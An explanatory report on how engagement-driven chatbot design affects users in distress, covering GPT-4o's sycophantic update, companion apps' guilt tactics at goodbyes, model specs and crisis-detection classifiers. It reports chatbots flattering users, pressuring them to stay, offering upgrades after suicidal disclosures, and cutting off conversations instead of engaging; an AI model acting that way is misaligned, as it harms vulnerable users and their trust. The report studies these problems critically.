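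That month the company prepared an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. Engineers combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including better use of user feedback, improved memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI later concluded that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

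Most of the test results supported releasing the new version. It generally did well on the company's standard tests, and users who tried it in the A/B test seemed to like it. Four employees told the Times that these users were also more likely to return daily to this version than to the other candidates.

The people who talked to the model at length were less happy with it, but OpenAI and three employees who spoke to the Times differ on how clearly they said so. OpenAI says some expert testers thought the behaviour "felt" slightly off, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on testing. The employees say the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI had no sycophancy test among its release checks, although its competitor Anthropic had developed one in 2022. The company had to weigh good test results against a few people's misgivings,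 and it decided to launch the model.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users soon complained of absurd flattery. When one jokingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", the chatbot said the idea had potential. OpenAI listed more serious faults, including validating doubts, fuelling anger, urging impulsive actions and reinforcing negative emotions. Late on Sunday it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began a full rollback, which took about a day.

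The rollback did not end the problem. OpenAI restored a version from late March, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic, and that version was one of them. The company did not want to lose its gains in maths, science and coding. Over the following months, the Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. These cases cannot show how many of those people would have fallen ill anyway, and some of the conversations began before the April update.

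In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight. In a fuller account a few days later, it said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process, let volunteers try some updates early, and announce even subtle changes along with their known limitations. It also committed to blocking a launch over behaviour such as deception or an unreliable personality, "even when metrics like A/B testing look good". Qualitative evidence could be enough to block a launch, so this commitment would have covered the testers' doubts in April.

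In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o as the default with GPT-5, which was less validating and pushed back against delusions. Some users said they had lost a friend. In October, Altman announced that the company had mitigated the serious mental health issues and that users would soon be able to choose a friendlier personality. The same month, Turley declared a "Code Orange" over competition, told staff that the safer chatbot was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. OpenAI's spokesperson said the company watches return rates because they show that ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to. In April, however, the return rate had been higher for a version that the company withdrew within days of its release.

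GPT-4o remained available to people who wanted it. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would retire the model on 13 February, and users protested again. Only 0.1% of ChatGPT's users still chose it each day. Fortune estimated this at about 100,000 people, assuming 100 million daily users, but the Times had reported hundreds of millions, which would bring the estimate to several hundred thousand.

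### Pressure to stay

Users of companion chatbots say goodbye, which gives companies a chance to keep them engaged that a search engine lacks. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) examined how chatbots respond to these goodbyes. They had an AI model play the user on six popular apps, exchange four messages with a chatbot and then say it was leaving. They repeated this 200 times per app, and two people coded the replies.

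The chatbots used emotional pressure in 59% of replies on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.ai, 13.5% on Chai and none on Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation. The widely quoted average of 37% excludes Flourish; including it lowers the average to 31%. The audit cannot show whether a company wrote this behaviour into its product or a model picked it up in training, but Flourish's result suggests that a company can avoid it.

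To test whether the pressure works, the researchers had 1,161 US adults chat for 15 minutes with a companion they had built, say goodbye, and receive one of six replies at random. Another 1,137 people only read such an exchange and rated, out of 100, how likely they would be to stop using the app.

| Reply to the goodbye | Seconds spent afterwards | Messages sent afterwards | Intention to quit the app |
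|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Neutral farewell | 16 | 0.2 | 46 |
| Hint of something still to say | 98 | 3.6 | 43 |
| Pretence of physical restraint | 63 | 1.6 | 74 |
| Demand for an answer | 55 | 1.5 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 | 1.0 | 48 |
| Plea of need | 42 | 0.9 | 70 |

All five tactics kept people chatting longer than the neutral farewell did. Curiosity and anger explained the extra use, but enjoyment did not. Among people who kept typing, three quarters repeated that they wanted to leave, and many did so politely. One reassured the chatbot, "You have been more than enough."

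Begging (bottom row) annoyed people, so a company that tracks complaints and cancellations might notice and remove it. The hint of something still to say (second row) held people longest and did not harm the imaginary company's reputation. A company guided by ordinary business measures would therefore remove the crude tactics and keep the most effective one.

The participants were adults paid to take part in a study, and the extra time was about a minute. Nobody has measured how such a message affects someone who, at two in the morning, has finally decided to sleep.

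### Sales offers after a disclosure

*Evaluating Generative AI Psychotherapy Chatbots Used by Youth* reports that CHAI and Replika offered upgrades after suicidal disclosures. Three raters played two young people, a high school student with social anxiety and a college student with depression, on the free versions of five chatbots. They held four conversations with each chatbot, steering them towards suicidal thoughts near the end. Replika also promoted subscriptions at other points, and CHAI's chatbot asked the rater to promise not to act on the thoughts, a technique that lacks evidence.

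Twenty role-played conversations from 2024 cannot show how often real users met such offers, or whether they still do. A likely explanation is that the sales prompt appears after a set number of messages or when the user tries a paid feature, regardless of what the user has just written. But to the user, the offer looks like a reply to their message.

Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy at OpenAI, said some of the harm from training chatbots to keep people coming back "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". A former OpenAI safety researcher told the Times about an earlier case involving Replika, which used OpenAI's model at the time. When Replika began charging for erotic messages, distraught users wrote that they needed their companions to manage depression and suicidal tendencies.

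### What teenagers report

Sameer Hinduja and Justin Patchin surveyed 3,466 Americans aged 13 to 17. According to Florida Atlantic University's *60% of U.S. Teens Have Tried AI Chatbots, 11.4% Use Them Daily*, about 23% said a chatbot had manipulated or pressured them. Between 13% and 19% said one had encouraged behaviour with real consequences, including illegal acts, risky activities and self-harm or suicidal thoughts. Thirteen-year-olds reported several of the harms more often than older teenagers did.

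Of the teenagers who had used a chatbot, 47.1% reported at least one of 13 harms, according to *Setting Boundaries for AI Companions* (Gallagher, 2026). The university's release at one point gives this as a share of all the teenagers surveyed, which is less plausible because those who had never used a chatbot had no such experience to report. Since 60.2% had used one, the figure comes to about 28% of all the teenagers surveyed.

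The survey relied on teenagers' memories rather than transcripts. One 14-year-old might report a chatbot's repeated questions as pressure, while another might not mention a guilt trip because it felt like friendship. A teenager who asked a character to play a villain could truthfully report that it urged a crime. The survey also cannot link any of these experiences to a company's pursuit of engagement. Still, its results are a reason to read the conversations themselves, starting with those of the youngest users.

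### Whether heavy use makes people worse

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the first large experiments on this question, run by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. The researchers asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. Those who used it most ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting levels. But participants chose how long to talk, so a bad month could have caused both the long chats and the loneliness. The study also had no comparison group that went without a chatbot.

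One of its randomised comparisons also complicates the case against engaging design. People who talked to an AI with an expressive voice, designed to engage them emotionally, spent longer with it than people who typed (6.2 minutes a day against 4.4), but reported less dependence for the same amount of use. This advantage faded among heavy users.

*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users, and 439 of them again about a year later. People who stayed strongly engaged reported lower wellbeing, and the link was mainly through spending less time with other people in person. The associations were small. The same follow-up survey measured later chatbot use, time with people and wellbeing, so the study cannot show whether chatbots reduced time with friends or people with fewer friends turned to chatbots. A study of Chinese adolescents, which Nagata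 and colleagues summarise, favours the second explanation, because anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on AI but dependence did not predict worse mental health.

Randomised trials avoid this problem, and their results are mixed. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) compared using Replika with playing a game for three weeks. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes what appears to be the same trial and reports that the chatbot had no overall effect on loneliness or relationships, and that four weeks later the word games had proved more habit-forming. Kirk and colleagues found that a month of conversations did not discernibly benefit participants' psychological or social health, even though they became attached.

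In the newest trial, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, 2026) blocked AI assistants for 625 regular ChatGPT users, some for two weeks and the rest for one day. The two-week group became less lonely by a tenth of a standard deviation, a small effect, and saw more people in person. They were still less lonely two weeks after the block ended, though only 442 people responded at that point. Their mood and wider wellbeing did not detectably change.

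These people mostly used ChatGPT for practical tasks, so we can infer little from the result about emotional reliance. Some had asked a friend or colleague for help instead of the chatbot. Those who had held an account for longer benefited more, but the amount of time people had spent with AI each day made no difference.

None of these trials recruited people because they were in crisis, and no ethics board would let researchers assign suicidal people to a flattering chatbot. Experiments support the claims that a chatbot's warmth makes users more attached to it and that emotional pressure delays their leaving. The claim that engagement-driven design has caused deaths or psychotic episodes is plausible but unproven. It rests on case histories and transcripts, including those in the lawsuits covered in a later section. A company does not need proof of this claim to stop practices that bring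 users little or no benefit.

### Design rules

Companies can most easily give up the use of guilt and false suspense to keep users from leaving when they say goodbye. In the experiments, users stayed longer but did not enjoy the conversation more, so these tactics have almost no benefit to weigh against the risk. A company can remove them for everyone, which also protects people whose distress its detection would miss.

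Other prompts have legitimate uses, but a company needs a rule that stops upgrade offers, reminders to come back and suggestions for new topics once a user shows signs of distress. The rule must cover parts of the product that the model does not control, such as the sales prompt and the next morning's phone notification. It should also cover the message limit on a free account, because cutting someone off mid-disclosure until they pay is a sales offer too. It should not stop a chatbot from asking a person in immediate danger to stay in the conversation until they have reached someone who can help.

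For changes to the model itself, the company needs guardrail metrics, which are measures that must not get worse even if others improve. These could include how often the chatbot agrees with a hopeless statement, affirms a delusion or discourages a user from talking to other people. The team should set the limits before it sees the results, and someone whose performance review does not depend on growth should be able to stop the launch. In April 2025, OpenAI's testers expressed doubt about a launch, but the company went ahead with it.

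How the veto works matters as much as who holds it. A rule that blocks a launch only when harm has clearly risen will pass almost anything in a small test. Suppose that 15 people in crisis try the new version and none gets a harmful reply. The true rate could still be as high as 18%, because

0.82¹⁵ ≈ 0.05

and a version that harmed 18% of such people would therefore get through 15 of them cleanly about one time in twenty. With 150 people and no harmful replies, the ceiling falls to about 2%. The better rule is to launch only when the evidence puts harm below the limit. If the A/B test is too small for that, the team has to find the evidence elsewhere, for instance in simulated conversations.

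The company should also report results separately for the users most at risk: people who have shown signs of distress, minors, and long-term users. Daily hours alone are a poor guide to risk, since Zhao and colleagues found that hours of use did not predict who gained from stopping. Some comparisons should run for months, because the attachment that Kirk and colleagues measured took weeks to build. The team should choose a few groups in advance, because if it checks 20 at the usual 5% threshold, it can expect one false alarm, and staff who see false alarms every week learn to ignore them.

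A guardrail metric, such as the rate of harmful replies, can itself be a bad target. A model that learns to change the subject whenever someone mentions despair will give fewer harmful replies, but it will also help less. The company therefore also has to measure how often the chatbot deflects or ends a conversation after a user discloses distress, and be as willing to stop a launch over that rate as over the rate of harmful replies.

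## Writing the priority into a model's rules

A team has to write down what counts as a harmful reply before it can block a launch over one. The leading developers do this in long public documents about how their models should behave. OpenAI's is called the Model Spec, and Anthropic's is called a constitution. Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for its models in September 2026.

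### From a document to a reply

A sentence in such a document affects a model only after the developer trains the model on it. In a method that Anthropic published in 2022, the model drafts an answer, criticises the draft against a written principle and rewrites it. The developer fine-tunes the model on the rewritten answers. The model then compares pairs of answers using the same principles, and its choices supply the reward for reinforcement learning. The current version of *Claude's Constitution* describes itself as crucial to training and as the final authority over Anthropic's other guidance for Claude.

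After training, a deployer gives the model standing instructions for a particular product, which users normally don't see, and each user adds their own requests. Suppose the deployer of a homework app instructs the model to discuss only schoolwork, and a student types that they want to die. Whether the model follows that instruction depends on what the developer trained it to do when instructions conflict with a user's safety.

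Training can bring a model much closer to its rules without making it follow them every time. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company worked with more than 170 mental health experts on an update that cut replies falling short of its desired behaviour by 65% to 80%. If, hypothetically, ten in every hundred replies had fallen short before, two to four still would. *SpecEval* (2025) audited 16 models from six developers against more than 100 published statements about their behaviour and found compliance gaps of up to 20%. One of its examples is the April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which made the model sycophantic although OpenAI's rules already forbade sycophancy. According to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), the warning that models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec" still applies to the latest edition.

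### What the developers ask of their models

On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values: staying faithful to what people intend, minimising harm, being honest and open, strengthening people's ability to decide for themselves, and acting with care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand human values so that they can use good judgment in situations their instructions do not address. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises two of the values that matter most to people in distress. Minimising harm means respecting firm safety boundaries and considering the foreseeable consequences of an action. Care means attending to the circumstances of the people affected and following relevant social and professional norms.

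Those values can conflict. When someone who has nearly stopped eating asks for a stricter diet plan, faithfulness to intent is a reason to write the plan, while harm minimization and care are reasons to ask what is going on. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the new edition with the old and found that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they do not teach the model what to do in difficult cases. OpenAI also removed passages on kindness and loving humanity, which it classed as style guidance, and Mowshowitz considers that a mistake.

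OpenAI's more specific rules on distress are older. An early 2025 edition of its Model Spec, which Mowshowitz reviewed in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, had sections on not encouraging self-harm and on trying to prevent imminent harm. In October 2025, OpenAI extended the self-harm section to cover delusions and mania, and added a section against language that could isolate people or make them emotionally reliant on the chatbot.

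In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, from March 2026, OpenAI committed not to optimise its models for revenue or for time on the site that does not benefit the user. Nobody can tell from reading a transcript whether OpenAI has kept this commitment. The growth target in the company's October 2025 memo is compatible with it only if the additional use helps people.

OpenAI's rules for teenagers come closer to a strict ranking than its rules for adults. techyes' *OpenAI outlines how it wants ChatGPT to talk to teens* lists four principles that the company added to the Spec, and one puts teen safety first "even when it may conflict with other goals". For adults, OpenAI sets some fixed boundaries and asks the model to balance its values within them.

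Anthropic relies more on the model's character. In the constitution it published in January 2026, it asks Claude to consider people's long-term wellbeing as well as their immediate request, and not to flatter them or try to increase their engagement or reliance. Claude should be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is, someone we return to because they do us good. Reliance is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can provide it but should also help them find other sources of support.

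The test of reflection is hardest to apply to people in distress. Someone who talks to Claude every night after a bereavement may be grateful a year later, or may regret seeing so little of their friends, and Claude has to guess which while the person is still grieving. Anthropic also has a short list of hard constraints that Claude must never break, but they concern catastrophes such as mass-casualty weapons and a few other extreme acts. None is about suicidal users, so their protection depends on Claude's judgment and on defaults.

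Microsoft's draft code of conduct for AI puts human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026). Under the draft, a model must accept shutdown and must fail at a task rather than work around a rule. These requirements would help a distressed user only where one of the rules protects them. Microsoft had not yet trained models on the draft when it was published, and plans to use a revised version from 2027.

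### What deployers and users can switch off

OpenAI (2025) gives every instruction one of five levels of authority. Its word for a deployer is "developer", and Anthropic's is "operator".

| Level | Who sets the rule | Who can set it aside |
|---|---|---|
| Root | OpenAI, in the Spec | Nobody |
| System | OpenAI, in the Spec or in a message to the model | OpenAI |
| Developer | The deployer, with some defaults from OpenAI | The deployer can replace the defaults; OpenAI's higher rules prevail over both |
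| User | The user, with some defaults from OpenAI | The deployer or the user, by saying so |
| Guideline | OpenAI | The deployer or the user, even by implication |

Mowshowitz found this order fundamentally unchanged in the October 2026 edition. The sections on self-harm and on emotional reliance were at root level in 2025, so neither a companion app nor its user could override them. But the new edition puts less emphasis on physical harm when it explains what root rules are for.

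OpenAI promises that people will have easy access to trustworthy safety-critical information in its own consumer products, including ChatGPT. It encourages other companies that build on its models to do the same but does not require it, though they must still follow its usage policies. A person who confides in a companion app may therefore have a weaker guarantee of getting emergency information than a ChatGPT user, even if both products use the same model.

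OpenAI gives deployers this freedom partly because it trusts that those who impose overly restrictive rules on users "will be less competitive in an open market". This argument is plausible for a shopping assistant that refuses to discuss refunds. It is much weaker for products serving people in distress, because the market can reward the wrong behaviour. In experiments by De Freitas and colleagues, the most effective way of delaying a user's goodbye did not harm the app's reputation.

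The 2025 edition also tells the model to default to inaction when two root principles conflict, which could cause trouble in an emergency. Suppose someone has taken an overdose and asks whether the amount is dangerous. A rule against giving information about lethality is a reason not to answer, but a rule about preventing imminent harm is a reason to answer, and silence could be fatal. The model can follow both rules by telling the person to get emergency help now without discussing the amount, but it has to look for that response instead of treating the conflict as a reason to do nothing.

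Anthropic states its minimum more directly. Deployers may restrict what Claude does, but they may not turn it against its users. Whatever a deployer's instructions, Claude should tell users what it cannot help with so they can look elsewhere, and should point them to emergency services or give basic safety information when life is at risk. It should not manipulate users against their own interests. In the homework app, Claude could decline to discuss the student's life at length, but it could not just remind the student to stick to algebra.

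Users can also relax some of Claude's defaults, such as by asking it to stop suggesting professional help when they talk about personal problems, as long as there are no signs of risk. Anthropic wants Claude to be more suspicious of requests to loosen a safeguard than of requests to tighten one. The constitution covers Anthropic's main general-access models, and the company acknowledges that some specialised models do not fully fit it.

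### Fixed rules and trained judgment

The Jed Foundation, an American nonprofit that works to prevent suicide among teenagers and young adults, wants much less left to judgment. The Jed Foundation's *Open Letter to the AI and Technology Industry* calls for "hard-coded" safety protocols and sets out six lines that companies serving young people must not cross:

- They must not bypass signals of distress, and must provide a warm handoff to crisis services.
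- They must not provide content about lethal means, including in role play and hypotheticals.
- They must not offer emotionally responsive companions to anyone under 18.
- They must not replace human connection, and must never encourage young people to hide distress from trusted adults.
- They must not let engagement override safety or let safeguards weaken during long sessions.
- They must not exploit young people's emotional data.

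Rules like these are easy to audit. A tester can check whether a chatbot discusses suicide methods with a 15-year-old, and one such reply is a violation, whereas two competent clinicians might disagree about whether a reply showed good judgment. It is also harder to argue a model out of a rule. A suicidal person may spend hours giving a chatbot reasons to make an exception, and a model trained to weigh reasons can eventually make one, especially if it is sycophantic. A company can put some rules outside the model, in a separate program that blocks a reply however persuasive the user has been.

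A rule can be simple and predictable but still bad for the user. According to Saltz and Leibowicz, when Gemini flagged a message as very likely to concern suicide or self-harm, Google's approach as of February 2026 was for it to redirect the person to crisis resources without continuing the conversation. Compliance with that rule is easy to verify, but the rule may leave a frightened person with nobody to talk to. The Jed Foundation itself criticises platforms for shutting young people out.

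Even the Foundation's own rules need interpretation. It forbids companies to personalise anything based on a young person's emotional state, yet it wants safeguards to tighten as vulnerability rises, which is a form of personalisation. It wants companies to switch off personalised notifications designed to drive engagement, but it also wants chatbots to send a caring message 24 to 72 hours after a crisis. A human reader can see that the Foundation objects to exploitation and not to care, but a program that blocked all notifications would also block the caring message.

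This is the main argument for judgment, which can take account of why a rule exists. Anthropic adds that a rigid rule can teach a model unintended lessons. Training Claude always to recommend professional help, even when that does not serve the person, may teach it that protecting itself matters more than helping. The model would then have the same confusion between avoiding harm and avoiding blame. The worry is reasonable, but Anthropic presents it as a risk and has not shown that it happens with crisis referrals.

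OpenAI and Anthropic both combine rules with judgment, though Mowshowitz sees them moving apart, with OpenAI relying on rules of action and Anthropic on character and virtue. A fixed rule makes sense where exceptions almost never help anyone and a mistake could be fatal, such as a rule against giving instructions for suicide or withholding emergency information. Judgment is better suited to deciding whether a bleak remark is a joke, or whether a grieving user wants advice.

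### A companion told to keep the user talking

Suppose a deployer instructs its companion persona to keep each conversation going as long as possible. At one in the morning, a user who has been crying for hours writes that they should go to bed.

Under OpenAI's order of authority, the deployer's instruction outranks the user's wish to leave, but the root rule against fostering isolation and reliance outranks the deployer. The persona should therefore not plead loneliness or imply that nobody else understands the user. Claude may also adopt a persona, but Anthropic's ban on manipulating users means it can't use guilt or false urgency.

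The case is much less clear if the deployer writes something milder, such as "be curious about the user's day and end with a question". Most people would find that friendly, but it could keep this user up until 3 a.m. Neither company defines when warmth becomes pressure. OpenAI's commitment about time on the site does not settle this, because it concerns how OpenAI trains its models, not what a deployer asks of them.

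The Jed Foundation proposes the simplest answer, which is to ban AI companions for minors and allow adults simulated relationships only as practice in particular skills, such as communication. That would end the problem, but it would also take away the support that some isolated adults get from companions.

### A user who never wants to see a crisis line

A user tells a chatbot never to show them a crisis line because the last time they called one, the police came to their door. A week later, they complain about their manager. The chatbot should respect the request and leave out the crisis line, and nothing in OpenAI's or Anthropic's rules prevents this. If the user then writes that they plan to kill themselves tonight, Anthropic's rules require Claude to give emergency information despite the earlier request, because a life is at risk.

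OpenAI's rules lead to a similar result less directly. A later message can supersede an earlier one from the same person by changing the context, and disclosing a plan surely does. Under the new edition, the model should also consider how users might respond if they saw consequences they had overlooked or had a chance to think more deliberately. The model may raise such points, but it should not treat its prediction of what someone will eventually want "as a decision the user has already made". This protects people from paternalism, but it does not settle whether showing the number would be a reminder or would override the user's choice.

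The hardest case is passive suicidal thoughts, which are more serious than a bad day at work but fall short of a plan. Many people live with them for years. If any mention of them counts as a sign of risk, Anthropic's opt-out will rarely apply to the people with most reason to want it. If they don't count, the chatbot may withhold a crisis line number from someone whose condition is getting worse. The Jed Foundation wants the system to route young people to a crisis line or a trained human whenever warning signs appear, which is at least unambiguous.

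The model may also be unable to keep the promise. Anthropic's crisis banner comes from a separate classifier, so it could appear after Claude has agreed to leave the number out. In a long ChatGPT conversation, OpenAI's system may drop older messages, and the user may not know that the model can no longer see their request or the reason for it. An honest chatbot would agree to stop raising the subject itself, but would add that the product might still display a crisis line and that it will bring the subject up again if the user's life seems to be in danger.

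### A novelist writing about suicide

Suppose a novelist asks for help with a chapter in which a character kills herself. Most of what the chapter needs, such as the character's state of mind or her brother's anger at the funeral, is no more dangerous than published fiction, but a request for an accurate method is harder to handle.

Anthropic asks Claude to weigh the value of creative work against possible misuse, and to imagine everyone who might plausibly send the same message. Suppose 1,000 people ask for the method and 20 of them are at risk. Even if Claude recognises 16 of the 20, it will give lethal information to the other four, while 980 writers get a detail their scenes don't need. Refusing the detail is the better policy, so weighing the request this way leads to the same answer as the Jed Foundation's fixed rule. OpenAI also reaches that answer, by listing self-harm instructions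 among the harms that limit a model's obedience to users. Saltz and Leibowicz cite a real example, an autobiographical essay by the writer Django Ellenhorn, who got past a chatbot's safeguards under a pretext while actively suicidal.

The same calculation supports writing the rest of the chapter. Refusing to describe the character's despair would fail 980 writers and protect few of the other 20, some of whom may be writing because it helps them.

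No document specifies what the model should do when the character starts to resemble the user. For example, the user may have mentioned losing a job last month, and now the character has lost the same job and is giving away her books. In its new guidance on context, OpenAI wants the model to use what it remembers about a user without overgeneralising. Novelists often borrow from their own lives, so the resemblance might mean nothing, but it is reason enough for the model to pause the chapter and ask how the user is doing.

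## Detecting that a user is at risk

Rules for helping people in crisis have no effect until the system recognises that a user may be in crisis. The chatbot itself may notice as it reads the conversation. A separate classifier can also read the user's messages and act regardless of what the chatbot writes, as Anthropic's does when it adds a crisis banner. Either way, the system has to judge from text what a clinician would judge from an interview, a medical history and perhaps a talk with the family.

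### What the system reads

The message "I can't do this any more" could come from a student stuck on an essay or from a person in danger. The rest of the conversation usually shows which. The person may also have described a suicide attempt in a session last month, and their account may suggest that they are 15.

According to Saltz and Leibowicz, all the companies they compared have at least filters that react to words or phrases in a single message. OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025) adds that its classifiers assess images and audio as well as text. Detecting risk across several messages is harder. Saltz and Leibowicz cite a 2025 assessment by the child safety nonprofit Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford. The chatbots they tested had improved on explicit crisis messages but missed warning signs that emerged gradually, because they processed each message independently.

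Risk can also build up across separate conversations. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short factual notes that a model writes about earlier signs of danger for ChatGPT to use in later conversations. They cover suicide, self-harm and harm to others, but not delusions or eating disorders. In OpenAI's tests of difficult cases spanning several conversations, the update increased safe responses on suicide and self-harm by 39%. The company gives no starting rate, so the rate could have risen from 40% to 56% or from 70% to 97%.

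### What a classifier returns, and what it triggers

OpenAI's moderation tool, which other companies can build into their products, returns continuous scores for self-harm, for the intent to self-harm and for instructions. A developer then decides which scores should trigger which response. Krishnan, Ahn and Kim (2026), in *Beyond the Flag*, tested whether such scores could support a graded response. A psychiatrist sorted 516 posts from a Reddit forum about suicide into four levels, each calling for different help:

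| Level | What the post contains | What it calls for |
|---|---|---|
| Indicator | Worry about someone else, or a general mention of suicide | Available resources |
| Ideation | Hopelessness or a wish not to exist, without a plan | Conversation, a safety plan and follow-up |
| Behaviour | Thoughts of a method, access to means, urgency | Prompt evaluation and putting means out of reach |
| Attempt | A past or current attempt, a goodbye or an immediate plan | Emergency care |

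The moderation tool separated the two lower levels from the two higher ones well. But it placed 21 of the 54 ideation posts and 69 of the 123 behaviour posts in the most severe category. A product that called for emergency care at that level would do so for more than a third of the people with passive thoughts. The researchers set the cut-offs by hand. Better ones might help, but the scores for neighbouring levels overlapped too much for any cut-off to separate them cleanly.

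General-purpose models did better at grading when the researchers gave them clinical definitions of each level. The best, Claude Haiku 4.5, graded 59% of posts correctly, compared with about 50% for the moderation tool. However, the same psychiatrist wrote the definitions, the models' instructions and the reference labels, which favours the models that received those instructions.

*Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes the two-stage classifier in Ash, an app built for mental health support. A fast model flags anything that might concern suicide or self-injury, and a slower language model then checks the flags. If the language model confirms a suicide risk, the app shows a banner with crisis resources and monitors the chatbot's replies more closely for up to five turns. The chatbot can meanwhile carry on an ordinary conversation, which is useful when someone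 is talking about an attempt from years ago.

Other products respond more forcefully. Olisaeloka, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots*, describe one that bypassed ChatGPT and sent a prewritten reply, and another that blocked further use of the app. OpenAI may alert a relative or friend the user has chosen, but only after automated systems and trained reviewers have assessed the case (*Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT*, 2026).

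### Explicit and implicit signals

Signs that a user is at risk can be explicit, such as a message saying they want to kill themselves, or implicit, so that a reader has to infer the danger. Saltz and Leibowicz's examples of implicit signs are feeling like a burden, feeling cut off from other people, and using more personal pronouns and emotional words. Each is weak evidence, because many lonely people who are in no danger write the same way.

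Some people develop private language. One Ash user had told the chatbot their code for self-harm and for how close they felt to acting. When the user later wrote only in code, the classifier did not react, but the chatbot recognised the meaning and offered crisis resources.

Other kinds of distress can look like ambition or good habits. Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) reports on tests by the company Mpathic, in which chatbots handled explicit suicide risk better than less clear cases and missed subtle signs of eating disorders. The tests included users who presented disordered eating as discipline or fitness. A person in a manic episode may ask for help with a grand business plan without mentioning their mood, because they do not think they are ill.

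Practical questions after a loss are particularly hard to read. Suppose a man writes that his wife has died, and an hour later asks how to find a new home for his dog. He may be moving to a smaller flat, or he may be putting his affairs in order. Some invented numbers show how the evidence adds up:

- One in 1,000 people who ask this question is at risk.
- People at risk are five times as likely as the others to have mentioned a recent loss. Knowing about the loss raises the probability to about 0.5%.
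- They are also ten times as likely to have written, in an earlier conversation, that they feel like a burden. Knowing that too raises it to about 5%.

The last step assumes that the two clues are independent, but bereavement can itself make people feel like a burden, so 5% is probably too high. Even at 5%, about 19 in 20 such people would only want a good home for the dog. It would be absurd to refuse to answer, or to give advice on rehoming pets without mentioning his wife.

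### Why most flags are wrong

Suppose a classifier checks a million users, of whom 0.15% are at risk, as in OpenAI's estimate. It flags 90% of the people at risk (its sensitivity) and correctly clears 99% of the rest (its specificity).

| | At risk | Not at risk | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Flagged | 1,350 | 9,985 | 11,335 |
| Not flagged | 150 | 988,515 | 988,665 |

The share of flags that are correct is

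1,350 / 11,335 ≈ 12%

About seven in eight flags are wrong, even though the classifier is right about 99% of users. More than 600 users are not at risk for every one who is, so wrongly flagging a small share of them produces most of the flags.

With 1.2 billion weekly users, the same classifier would raise 13.6 million flags a week. If an employee spent five minutes on each, the company would need about 28,000 full-time reviewers.

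A second check, like the one in Ash, can remove many of the false flags. If it keeps 95% of the correct flags and removes 90% of the false ones, about 1,283 correct and 999 false flags remain, so 56% are correct. But the second check also increases the number of people missed from 150 to about 218.

Predicting who will die by suicide is much harder than recognising who is in distress now. *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?* (Elbarbary, Alfudoul and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 17 machine learning models for predicting suicide. For most of the models, at most 1% of the people flagged as at risk went on to die by suicide.

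### When to act

Whether a flag that is probably wrong justifies a response depends on the costs of the two possible mistakes. Let *p* be the probability that the user is at risk, *C_fp* the cost of acting needlessly (a false positive) and *C_fn* the cost of failing to act when the person needed it (a false negative). Acting is a mistake only if the user is not at risk, so its expected cost is (1 − *p*) × *C_fp*. The expected cost of doing nothing is *p* × *C_fn*. The system should act when doing nothing would cost more:

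*p* × *C_fn* > (1 − *p*) × *C_fp*

which rearranges to

*p* > *C_fp* / (*C_fp* + *C_fn*)

If missing someone at risk does 100 times as much harm as showing a crisis-line message needlessly, the message is worth showing when the probability that the user is at risk is above 1/101, or about 1%. A more intrusive step, such as alerting a relative, might do half as much harm when needless as missing someone would. The threshold for that step would be 0.5/1.5, or about 33%.

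In the example, a flag from the first classifier means a 12% chance that the person is at risk. That justifies the message but not the call to a relative. After the second check, the chance rises to 56%, which would justify both. Among people the first classifier does not flag, the chance is about 0.015%, too low to justify even the message.

A miss must be weighed by the harm that acting would have prevented, which may be much less than all the harm the person suffers. If a crisis-line message helps only one in ten of the people who need it, a miss is ten times as bad as a needless message instead of 100 times, and the threshold for sending the message rises to about 9%. A fifth message in one evening probably helps less than the first and annoys more, so its threshold should be higher still.

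The rule also needs a real probability. A classifier score of 0.7 means a 70% chance of danger only if the developer has checked that about 70% of people with that score are at risk. A chatbot's stated confidence can be misleading. Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues (2026), in *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*, asked chatbots how urgently people needed care and how confident the chatbots were in their answers. The chatbots reported high confidence in 96% of their answers, including all 23 in which they underrated an emergency.

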